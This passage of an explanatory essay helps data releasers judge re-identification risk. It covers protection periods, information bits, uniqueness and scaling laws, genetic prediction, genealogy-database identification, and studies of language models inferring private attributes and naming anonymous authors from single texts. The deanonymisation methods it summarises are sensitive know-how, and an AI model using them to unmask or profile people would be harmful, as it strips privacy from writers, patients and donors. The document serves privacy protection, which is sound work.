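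The manager's "12 years" looks more precise than it is. If she thinks the inference could become feasible at any time between 6 and 30 years from now, comparing 10 years with the middle of that range would be misleading. She should estimate the probability that the inference will become feasible within 10 years, then decide whether she can accept a risk of, say, 20% on behalf of members who will mostly never hear of the decision.

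### Protection periods for different facts

How long the data must stay safe, x, depends on what could end the harm. The periods below are provisional judgements for invented people, and a releaser who knows the data may reasonably choose others. The last two columns show how many years of exposure would follow if an inference became feasible in 15 years. The first of these is for a single file, and the second is for the last file in a series that takes three years to stop.

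| Data | What ends the harm | Protection period (x) | Exposure, single file | Exposure, series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location trace of a daily routine | The person moves house or changes jobs | 5 years | none | none |
| Lifelong diagnosis, patient aged 40 | Death at 85 | 45 years | 30 years | 33 years |
| Genome, donor aged 30 | Death at 90 of a child born in 5 years | 95 years | 80 years | 83 years |
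| Political opinion, person aged 30 | Death at 85, if a hostile government takes power | 0 to 55 years | up to 40 years | up to 43 years |

A location trace is mainly useful to a stalker or burglar while the person it tracks keeps the same routine. But a trace that includes three weeks at a psychiatric hospital also reveals a probable diagnosis, so it needs protection for as long as the diagnosis does, even after the routine changes.

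Some diagnoses stay sensitive much longer than others. The influenza in Governor Weld's 1996 hospital record was probably harmless within weeks, while a diagnosis of schizophrenia can affect someone's job prospects for life. A diagnosis of Huntington's disease also affects the patient's children, each of whom has a 50% chance of inheriting it. US health privacy rules protect medical records for 50 years after the patient's death.

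Genomes must stay safe the longest because relatives share parts of them. A child inherits half of the donor's genome and a grandchild about a quarter, so the data partly describes people who have not been born and cannot consent. The table stops at the donor's first child, but a grandchild born 32 years after that child, and who also lived to 90, would extend the period to 127 years.

Data about a person's political opinions may be harmless when it is released and become harmful later. Americans could legally join the Communist Party in the 1930s, but many of those members lost their jobs because of it in the late 1940s and 1950s. For this kind of data, x depends on a political forecast. If the chance that a hostile government takes power is 1% each year, the chance that it happens within 40 years is about 33%. Legal limits on using the data might not help then, because the government analyzing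 the data would also make the laws.

One reference point is how long governments keep individual census returns closed, which is 72 years in the United States and 100 in Britain. These periods are conventions, but both countries have long experience with official statistics, and both chose a period close to a human lifetime.

A whole file needs protection for as long as the longest-lasting fact about its youngest member remains sensitive. Ten years is far too short for the leisure centre's file if it includes a teenager whose absences suggest epilepsy, though the manager might choose that period when thinking of the 68-year-old swimmer.

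### Where a dataset differs from a cipher

With a cipher, everyone agrees beforehand that the adversary wants the key or the message, and anyone can check whether an attack has recovered it. The leisure centre cannot list its secrets beforehand. Its detailed file might reveal an operation, a pregnancy, or an affair between two members who are always absent in the same weeks. Each possible secret has its own z, and some have not occurred to anyone. Inferences also become accurate gradually. An analyst might be right about the operation 30% of the time in 2030 and 80% in 2040, so the releaser has to decide how much more accurate than the baseline guess an inference must be before it counts as feasible.

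The second difference is that modern ciphers rest on hard problems that many mathematicians have studied, so experts can estimate how much computation an attack would take. Such an estimate proved useful after 30 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack, discovered by one of its unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a review panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even at the lowest security levels. The panel advised organisations to use the highest security level they can and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

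The episode still weakens the case for trusting old problems. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the two standards, and the panel expects the attack to improve. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described another attack discovered by AI, which significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme.

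But cryptographers could measure how much these discoveries mattered, whereas nobody has studied how hard it is to infer surgery from swimming records. It may be hard only because nobody has tried it. Once someone thinks to look for an eleven-week gap in the records, a computer can check all 10,000 members in under a second.

Cryptographers can also add a safety margin easily, because lengthening a key by one bit doubles the work of an adversary who has to try every key and adds almost no work for the user. The leisure centre can gain a margin only by removing detail that researchers want.

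Auxiliary data makes the comparison worse for the releaser. A swimming record might become easier to interpret when a neighbour posts holiday photographs, which would not make an encrypted message any easier to read. The date z therefore depends on what thousands of other people and organisations publish, which the leisure centre cannot influence.

Releasing the swimming file is safer in one respect than releasing an encrypted hospital record. Anyone who breaks the cipher gets the whole record, but the swimming file may not contain enough information to determine whether someone had an operation. If it doesn't, no future analyst could work that out from the file alone.

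Cryptographers make a related distinction between computational security, which relies on the adversary's limited computing power, and security that holds even against unlimited computing. RSA has the first kind. Its public number completely determines its prime factors, and the adversary lacks only the time to find them. A few ciphers have the second kind. Suppose a clinic and a patient secretly toss a coin before the clinic sends a one-word test result, "yes" or "no". If the coin landed heads, the clinic sends the opposite word. An eavesdropper who hears "yes" learns nothing, because either result was equally likely to produce it. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the same idea works for messages of any length if the random key is as long as the message and is used only once. For such a cipher, z never arrives, so x can be any length.

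Published datasets can use both kinds of protection. The hashed numbers in the New York taxi file had computational security at best. If the commission had assigned random codes instead and destroyed the list linking them to drivers, no amount of computing could have decoded the codes.

Something similar can hold for whole records. Suppose 40 women in the leisure centre's reduced file share a birth year and a visit count, and four of them had operations. An analyst who has only the file cannot tell which four, however powerful the computer, but one who also obtains a surgeon's appointment list can. A file can therefore be secure against unlimited computing without being secure against unlimited auxiliary data. Differential privacy addresses both, but for published statistics.

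A releaser could use a careful estimate of z to decide whether to publish a location trace with a protection period of five years. Such an estimate hardly helps with a genome whose period is 95 years, because nobody can forecast what analysts will be able to do in 2121. In that case, the releaser would do better to assume that every inference the data supports will eventually become feasible, and to ask how much an analyst with unlimited computing power could learn from the data.

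## Estimating the most the data could reveal

Someone releasing data can estimate the ceiling (the most that any analyst could infer from the data together with given auxiliary data) without guessing which model the analyst will use. They can estimate how well a record could identify a person by counting how many people fit its description. For any other fact about the person, they can estimate how much that fact varies among people with identical records.

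### Counting bits

Information theorists measure in bits how far a detail narrows a search. A detail that fits a share p of all people carries

> −log₂(p) bits

so a detail that halves the candidates is worth one bit, and one that leaves an eighth of them is worth three. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, used this formula to derive the 33 bits that single out one living person. (For a world population of about 8.3 billion, the exact figure is 32.95.) Someone who already knows that the swimmer is one of the leisure centre's 10,000 members needs only 13.3.

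The bits from different details can be added only if the details are independent. In EFF's example, a birthday gives 8.51 bits and a star sign 3.58, but the star sign adds nothing for someone who already knows the birthday. If they know only that the person was born in December, learning that she is a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits, because ten of the month's 31 days fall under that sign. To correct for overlap, the releaser works out what share of the people who fit all the earlier details also fit the next one.

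Suppose the leisure centre publishes years of birth instead of full dates, but also notes who pays the pensioner rate and who walks with a stick. The shares below are invented.

| Detail | Share of all people | Bits, counted separately | Share of those who fit the rows above | Bits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in district 12 | 1 in 830,000 | 19.7 | 1 in 830,000 | 19.7 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
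| Born in 1958 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 |
| Pays the pensioner rate | 1 in 5 | 2.3 | 19 in 20 | 0.1 |
| Walks with a stick | 1 in 32 | 5.0 | 1 in 8 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 34.3 | | 30.1 |

The details add up to more than 33 bits when counted separately, which seems enough to single the swimmer out. After the correction, they fall 2.9 bits short, which leaves about seven women who fit. If the centre also published her day and month of birth, the date would add 8.5 bits and almost certainly single her out.

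A bit count for a whole population is an average, and some people are much easier to single out than others. EFF calculates that living in ZIP code 90210, with 21,733 residents, reveals 18.2 bits, while living in 40203, with 452, reveals 23.8. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a total of 29.7 bits for ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Singling out one of the 248 million Americans counted in 1990 took 27.9 bits. If people were spread evenly over all the combinations, the extra 1.8 bits would make about 75% of them unique, between Golle's estimate of 63% and Sweeney's of 87%.

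### Unique people and named people

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone locations for 1.5 million people, recorded hourly to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and time, were enough to single out 95% of people. Singling out one person in 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits of information, so each point contributed about five. Uniqueness fell as roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution, so making the places and times ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

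The share of people who can be singled out depends on how much data each person leaves. In phone records from Shenzhen, where fewer customers call often, four points singled out nearly 75%, and more points raised this to only about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. Larger populations offer less protection than one might expect. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. They could prove only that four points would single out at least 22%, but they proved that five would single out at least 87%.

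For demographic details, the best-known figure comes from Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. They fitted a statistical model to census samples and calculated that 15 attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. (The abstract gives the figure for all Americans.)

Their main target was a common defence of releasing only a sample. If a file covers 1% of a company's customers, the one record that fits John Doe might belong to a customer outside the sample who fits him equally well. The model estimates p, the chance that a random person fits the description. In a population of n people,

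> chance that the person is unique = (1 − p)^(n−1)
>
> chance that a match is right = [1 − (1 − p)^n] / (np)

A match is more likely to be right than the person is to be unique, because an analyst who faces two candidates can still guess correctly. For the swimmer's full birth date, sex and district, np is 0.17, so she has an 84% chance of being unique and a match has a 92% chance of being right. For Governor Weld, Rocher and colleagues estimate these chances at 58% and 77%. The 58% is close to Barth-Jones's estimate of 62%. If the hospital record had also listed Weld's five children, the chance that a match was right would have risen from 77% to 99.8%.

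To identify someone from the 15 attributes, an analyst needs a source that lists them beside a name and records them in the same way. A uniqueness figure assumes the analyst has such a source, so it is an upper limit on how many people could be identified. Even perfect knowledge of the linking details may not be enough to identify someone. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports that matching photographs to genomes had a fairly low success rate even when the researchers used people's true traits instead of predicted ones.

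### How identification falls as the population grows

Small tests make identification look easier than it is, because a larger population contains more lookalikes. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, forecast the decline. They measure correctness, written κ, which is the share of people an analyst would match to the right record. If four people share a description, each has a one in four chance of a correct match, so together they contribute one. Correctness is therefore the number of distinct descriptions divided by the number of people:

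> κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − πᵢ)ⁿ]

Here πᵢ is the share of the population with description i, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of n people has it. Nobody knows all these shares, so the method describes them with two numbers fitted to small-scale results. These are the average number of bits and the heaviness of the tail, meaning how far the population spreads over rare descriptions. A technique that identifies 99% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000 should identify about 21% of 10,000.

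The second number is why the 33-bit rule can mislead. With an average of 40 bits, an analyst could identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on the tail of the distribution.

The researchers tested the law on 476 sets of results. When they forecast correctness in a population ten times larger, the typical error was 5 percentage points for exact matching on fixed details and 10 for machine-learning techniques such as face recognition. For a population a hundred times larger, the errors were 12 and 18 points.

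Their most quoted forecast is that one face-recognition program could identify 62% of all living people from a single photograph of each. The program was tested on a million faces, so the forecast extrapolates 7,500-fold, and machine-learning forecasts already had a typical error of 23 percentage points when extrapolating a thousandfold. The comparison between recognising faces and recognising writing style is more reliable. A program that recognised authors well in small groups lost accuracy quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, while the accuracy of face recognition fell very slowly as groups grew.

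The curves for faces and writing style describe particular programs, and a better program could beat them. Only the curve for exact matching is a true upper limit, because no program can distinguish two people with the same description. That curve is also an average, and Rocher and colleagues warn that a correctness of 5% still leaves some people identifiable.

### The lowest achievable error

The accuracy of attribute inference also has a limit. In the reduced file, the records of 40 women look the same, and four of these women had operations. The best guess for each woman is "no", which is wrong for four of the 40, so the lowest achievable error with this file alone is 10%. Suppose that in the detailed file, five of the 40, including all four who had operations, show a long gap followed by the warm pool. Guessing "yes" for those five and "no" for the rest produces one mistake in 40, or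 2.5%.

For quantities such as school grades, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the average squared error into two parts:

> prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people whose data is identical. Learning error is how far the model's predictions are from the true average outcome for each such group. A better model or more training examples can reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

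The general rule behind this is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If a model computes its answer Z from a record X and auxiliary data A, then for any fact Y about the person

> I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X, A)

where I is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds for any kind of processing, including hours of reasoning by a model that doesn't exist yet.

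Auxiliary data, A, is the weak point of this estimate because it can keep growing. A new fact about a particular person can reduce the lowest achievable error, but discovering a general pattern, such as the link between warm pools and new joints, can't, because the calculation already assumes that the analyst knows every such pattern. A releaser should therefore calculate the ceiling several times with different auxiliary data, such as what is public now, an insurer's customer records, and what a person's sister knows.

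Researchers can't directly observe the most a dataset could reveal. The best model so far gives only a lower bound. To set an upper bound, researchers have to understand where the variation that the model doesn't explain comes from.

### Outcomes that stay hard to predict

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much a very detailed file reveals about people's later lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used survey data on American children to predict six outcomes. The survey had followed the families from the child's birth to age nine, and the outcomes were measured at 15. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. With 12,942 variables available, the best score for school grades was an R² of 0.19, on a scale where 0 means guessing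 the average every time and 1 means perfect prediction. At that score, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One girl's father died after the last survey used for the predictions, and her grades collapsed. In the single term that counted, one boy did badly because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question covered. The researchers found no small set of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

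Later work has mostly confirmed the result. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen models did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). But the child's sex and height at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the best complex models. The study used only 2,121 families and standard methods, so some of the failure may be learning error that a newer model could reduce.

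A Dutch competition came closer to measuring the most that data could reveal. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict who would have a child within three years. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The best model using a detailed survey scored 0.76. The best using government registers scored 0.59, although it had data on about four million people. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.57.

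The researchers then simulated a population in which they knew everyone's age, partnership and wish for a child, leaving only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. Even with this information, a model could score at most about 0.86 to 0.94 on a population like the survey's. The limit is a range because it is uncertain how many births follow contraceptive failure. The best survey model found 66% of the people who had a child, and reaching the limit would mean finding between 83% and 99%. The limit assumes data on who wants a child, which the registers don't record, so the limit for register data may be lower.

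These results offer only limited reassurance about the swimmer, because much of the irreducible error came from events after the data ended, whereas her operation happened while the leisure centre was recording her visits. Lundberg and colleagues also expect better predictions over very short periods, or where an earlier measurement of the same thing exists. The evidence for a low ceiling on accuracy is therefore stronger for facts about someone's future than for hidden facts about their past.

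A ceiling also applies only to a particular dataset, and another kind of data about the same people may reveal more. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models reading essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted the writers' education about as well as genetic data did, or better. An essay can contain clues that a survey's questions don't cover.

### A formula that forecast an inference

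Geneticists had a formula for how well DNA would predict people's traits years before they had enough data to do it. It comes from Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*. A common form is

> r = √[ N h² / (N h² + M) ]

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and the true genetic contribution to a trait, and N is the number of people in the study that trained the predictor. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. M is the effective number of genome segments. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the genome behaves like tens of thousands of separate pieces, and the study has to estimate the effect of each one. The predictor explains a share h² × r² of the trait's total variation. As N grows, r approaches 1 and this share approaches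 its ceiling, h².

The table applies the formula to height, with M set at 60,000, a typical value for people of European ancestry. Twin studies put the heritability of height at about 0.8. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues estimated that the common genetic variants measured in most studies account for about 0.45 of the variation in height.

| People studied | Forecast with h² = 0.45 | Forecast with h² = 0.8 | Published result |
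|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12% | 32% | about 5% |
| 180,000 | 26% | 56% | about 10% |
| 1 million | 40% | 74% | |
| 5.4 million | 44% | 79% | 40% to 45% |

The 5% comes from the first three large studies, which *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* describes as "very discouraging". *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* gives the 10%, from a 2010 study. The last result is from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022). In people of European ancestry, its 12,111 variants explained 40% of the variation in height, and a larger set of common variants explained 45%.

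The early results fell below the forecast partly because they used only variants that passed a strict statistical test (54 at first, then 180), while the formula assumes a predictor that uses the whole genome. Someone deciding in 2010 whether to release data would have underestimated the 2022 result about fourfold by relying on the published 10%. The formula would have been nearly right with Yang's heritability estimate but far too high with the twin estimate. The close match at 5.4 million people mainly confirms Yang's estimate, because at that sample size the forecast is almost at its ceiling whatever the value of M.

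Adult heights within one sex typically differ from the average by about 7 cm, and a prediction that explains 45% of the variation reduces this only to about 5 cm. The baseline guess may be more accurate for someone who knows the family. According to *Predictive accuracy of combined genetic and environmental risk scores*, the first 54 variants predicted height less accurately than the average height of a person's parents. A releaser who publishes whole genomes should use the higher ceiling of 80%, because whole genomes also contain the rare variants that the 45% figure leaves out. The typical error would then be about 3 cm.

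For diseases, the formula can make data seem safer to release than it is. *Novel Genetic Analysis for Case-Control Genome-Wide Association Studies* found that Daetwyler and colleagues' version for studies comparing patients with healthy people underestimates accuracy, most of all for rare and highly heritable diseases, which are often the ones patients most want to keep private.

Prediction also works less well outside the groups that geneticists have studied most. The 12,111 height variants explained only 10% to 20% of the variation in height among people of other ancestries. Yengo and colleagues found similar genetic effects across ancestries, and attributed the gap mainly to differences in how common the variants are and in which neighbouring variants people inherit with them. The gap is therefore largely learning error, which larger and more varied studies could reduce, so a releaser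 can't rely on the gap to protect anyone for decades.

Predictions are also weaker between siblings. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, the association between genetic scores and school grades was 49% weaker within families than between them. For height, the drop was 12% and not statistically significant. In *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, the correlation for educational attainment was 0.256 among unrelated pairs and 0.089 among siblings. The scores therefore partly reflect family circumstances that go along with the genes. This matters for understanding what the genes do, but it gives a donor little protection from a stranger, who can use any correlation whatever its cause.

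Researchers are still improving these predictions. In 2026, *Genomic-Relatedness Matching Expands Population Coverage, Improves Power, and Reduces Bias* reported a method that raised accuracy for all three traits studied, and the pattern was similar among siblings.

### Relatives as auxiliary data

Identifying someone takes much less of their genome than predicting a trait does. A variant whose two forms are equally common carries 1.5 bits, so in theory 22 independent ones would supply the 33 bits needed to single out one person among eight billion. In practice, a few hundred variants are enough to identify most people through consumer genealogy databases, according to *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026).

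Public databases can help identify a person whose own name isn't in them. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek and colleagues showed that they could infer some men's surnames from unnamed genomes. Fathers usually pass on both a Y chromosome and a surname, and hobby genealogists had recorded the two together in public databases. The researchers estimated that the method would find the right surname for about 12% of white American men. Combined with a man's age and state, the surname typically left about a dozen candidates, or 3.6 bits of uncertainty.

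In 2018 Yaniv Erlich and colleagues extended the idea to both sexes and to distant relatives. As Nemecek and colleagues summarise it, a database covering about 2% of a population is enough to identify nearly anyone in that population through a third cousin or closer relative. So small a share is enough because people have many such relatives. If someone has 200, each with a 2% chance of being in the database, the chance that none of them is in it is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. With a database covering 0.5% of the population, that chance would be 37%.

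The database could therefore grow from 0.5% to 2% in a few years, raising the donor's chance of having a findable relative from 63% to 98% with no improvement in AI and no change to the published genome. A third cousin who bought a test could make her identifiable even if she kept her DNA out of every database.

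## Testing what language models infer from text now

Running current models on a dataset gives a lower limit to set beside the ceiling, because an analyst in 2045 will be able to infer at least as much as a model infers correctly today. Someone releasing written text can test for attribute inference and for authorship identification, which means naming the writer.

Suppose the leisure centre also wants to publish its members' comment cards without names. Member 4471 wrote this one:

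> Lovely to be back, though for now I only manage the warm pool, and I still take the steps one at a time.

A model could infer from the card alone that she is recovering from an operation. To name her, it would need samples of her writing or details of her circumstances from another source, so a member who writes a blog is more likely to be named than one who has never published anything.

### Eight facts about 520 Reddit users

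Programs that guess a writer's age or sex existed before ChatGPT, but researchers had to train each one on labelled examples. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could make such guesses without that training. They took 520 public profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. For each profile, they recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They gave the comments to nine models and asked for up to three guesses at each attribute.

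In an invented example similar to the real comments, someone complains about always getting stuck at a "nasty intersection" on the way to work, waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers at some intersections must turn right from the left lane.

GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). Meta's Llama 2 was clearly more accurate at a larger size, scoring 51% with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 66% with 70 billion. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling. They estimated that a model could do the work for a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time, or about half an hour.

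The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial redaction tool that blanked out places, dates, ages, numbers and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes tested, redaction reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points for the labels the researchers had found easiest to work out, but by only 8 points for the hardest. A tool like this deletes place names such as "Melbourne" but leaves indirect clues to location such as "hook turn".

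### The problem with labels made by readers

Staab and colleagues made their labels by reading the same posts that they later gave to the models. They could label 1,184 of the 4,160 facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people) and kept the 1,066 they were fairly sure of, so the test covered about a quarter of the facts. GPT-4 would have earned no credit for working out someone's birthplace from a turn of phrase that the researchers overlooked, and a correct answer about someone's age would have counted as a mistake if the researchers had misjudged it.

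This method leaves out the inferences that a forecaster needs to know about. GPT-4's score of 85.5% means that it usually agreed with careful human readers, and the test could not show that a later model had surpassed them. But the researchers gave themselves some advantages over the models, such as seeing the names of the forums. They needed those names for 51 labels, many of which GPT-4 inferred from the comments alone.

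The same flaw can also make models look too capable. The test scored only guesses about facts that a reader had already found in the text and left out guesses about the other three-quarters, so 85.5% is not the chance of guessing a randomly chosen fact about a randomly chosen user.

Labels can also come from what people state about themselves. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on identifying people from transcribed speech, describes RedDust, a dataset that labels more than 300,000 Reddit users with rules that pick out such statements. Each label rests on the writer's own word, but the dataset covers only people who state such things openly, and they may drop more hints than others do. Another dataset, SynthPAI, contains over 7,800 comments by AI agents playing invented people. The researchers know the true answers because they made them up, but the comments contain only the clues that a model could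 put there. For example, if early Parkinson's disease changed how people write in a way that nobody had noticed, the synthetic comments would not show that change.

### What synthetic people can and cannot show

Synthetic texts are still useful for comparing models, since every model gets the same questions and no real person is at risk. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested ten fairly small models on 525 synthetic texts published by Staab and colleagues. The larger model did better within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters did substantially worse than several smaller models, and Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion beat Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion.

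There are two reasons to be careful with that last result. Gemma 4 graded the free-text answers, including its own. The texts had also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them.

Photographs can add a lot to what a text reveals. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) created more than 500 synthetic social-media users and tested six models on their posts with and without pictures. With pictures, the models' average score for inferring age rose from 7 to 44 out of 100, and for sex from 19 to 93. Their average score for hobbies fell from 70 to 62, and no model scored above 6 for income.

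The 74-point improvement for sex is partly misleading. Random guessing would score about 50, so models that scored 19 from text alone must often have declined to answer or answered vaguely. Compared with random guessing, the gain is 43 points. Li and colleagues also compared four of the models with 20 graduate students. Google's Gemini averaged 54 and took a little over three hours, while the students averaged 37 and took about eight hours. The students did better on education, scoring 35 to Gemini's 16.5.

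Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, studied the replies that AI assistants write for their users. They gave an assistant an invented user's stored history, including three records that pointed to something sensitive, such as diabetes. The assistant then answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking, and a second model tried to guess the sensitive fact from the reply alone. The researchers repeated the test without the three records and subtracted the correct guesses in that baseline from those in the original run. This scoring method would also suit someone releasing data.

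When told not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never named the condition, but the second model still inferred it within three guesses in 25.2% of cases, after the subtraction. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the condition in 0.9% of cases, and the second model inferred it in 16.2%. The clues were requests for things such as a fridge for medicine or a low-salt meal. Someone who checked these replies only for the names of illnesses before releasing them would have approved nearly all of them.

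### Asking the writers

The most direct way to get labels is to ask the people who wrote the text. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They knew the volunteers' age, gender and country from a survey and platform records. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 to remove every message it flagged as a user stating such facts, then used the same model to guess the facts from the remaining messages.

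The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. The researchers trained the conventional program for this task.

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Conventional program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model found far more than the conventional program did about users' countries, but hardly anything extra about their ages. When it was right about country or gender, it had usually reached that answer within the first 5% of the person's history, so releasing only a short extract would have protected few of these users.

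Accuracy varied widely between groups. Llama 3.3 recognised 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and it took 165 of the 360 women for men. It misplaced about half of the Pakistani users, often in the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found that it treated technical questions as a sign of a young Western man and fluent English as a sign of an American. The model is therefore less likely to reveal the gender and country of a Pakistani woman who writes software than those of her male colleagues in Brazil, and more likely to get them wrong.

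Llama 3.3 was well behind the best models of 2026, so these scores probably understate what a current attacker could do. The study also shows that someone releasing data can combine real text, true labels and a baseline in one test.

### Naming the author

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished passages of her writing, about 150 words each, and it identified her as the author every time, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). Earlier models had guessed wrong. She had logged out and used a private browser window, and the model had no access to saved preferences or earlier chats, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026).

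Other writers repeated the test on themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that Claude needed as few as 124 words of her mother's eulogy to identify her, but 1,441 words of another piece. Tom Chivers of Semafor used a passage from his 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the model may have recalled the book from its training data.

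Semafor also reported that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Mills objected in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the people reporting these successes were famous. A fair test needs to use many texts by less prominent writers and count every wrong name as an error.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Frontier models need only one text*. Weinberg (2026) pointed out in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* that their first version, in November, included private reviews by only six people. The version of 1 December added 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written in 2020 for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference had never published these reviews or revealed who wrote which, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Co-author Hal Daumé,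 who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran this part alone, so the other co-authors never saw the reviews.

Each model received a single review and had to name its author, without web search, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

| Model | Developer | Reviews with the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% |
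| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |

The scoring accepted initials and missing middle names. When Desai and colleagues required an exact match, Fable 5.2 still scored 50.2%. Someone picking at random from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

This almost directly answers the question facing someone deciding whether to release data. If the conference had published the reviews unsigned in 2020, a researcher whose paper it had rejected could now paste the harshest review into a language model and have about an even chance of learning who wrote it.

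A real attacker would also use the public list of reviewers. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the list raised its score from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%, and the model reached about nine-tenths of that.

Some of this success comes from what people write about rather than how they write. For each of 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords on the paper's topic and asked it for two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it read the full text and had to name an author. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Deleting such citations is easy, but it would have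 helped only the 106 reviewers, out of more than 1,500, who had included one.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models correctly identified a paper's author 42% of the time. Human researchers were right 11% of the time, even though they had a few plausible candidates to choose from.

In the ICML test, a model could name only people whom it already knew. An attacker who has other texts to compare doesn't need a model that knows the writer. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026) describes a method for tens of thousands of candidate texts. A quick search cuts the collection down to perhaps a thousand. A language model then picks the likeliest match from each of many small groups, and the winners go into new groups until only a short list remains. Someone could use it to compare member 4471's comment card with years of letters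 to the local newspaper. (Agents that search the web for such material are a further step.)

### Whose writing the models know

ICML reviewers are researchers with papers online. To test a wider range of people, Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 new comments by 860 Reddit users and asked the models for the username behind each comment. Fable 5.2 correctly identified about 31% of them, Opus 5.5 about 17% and Argon about 10%. A username leads to everything else the person has posted from that account, though it doesn't by itself give their name.

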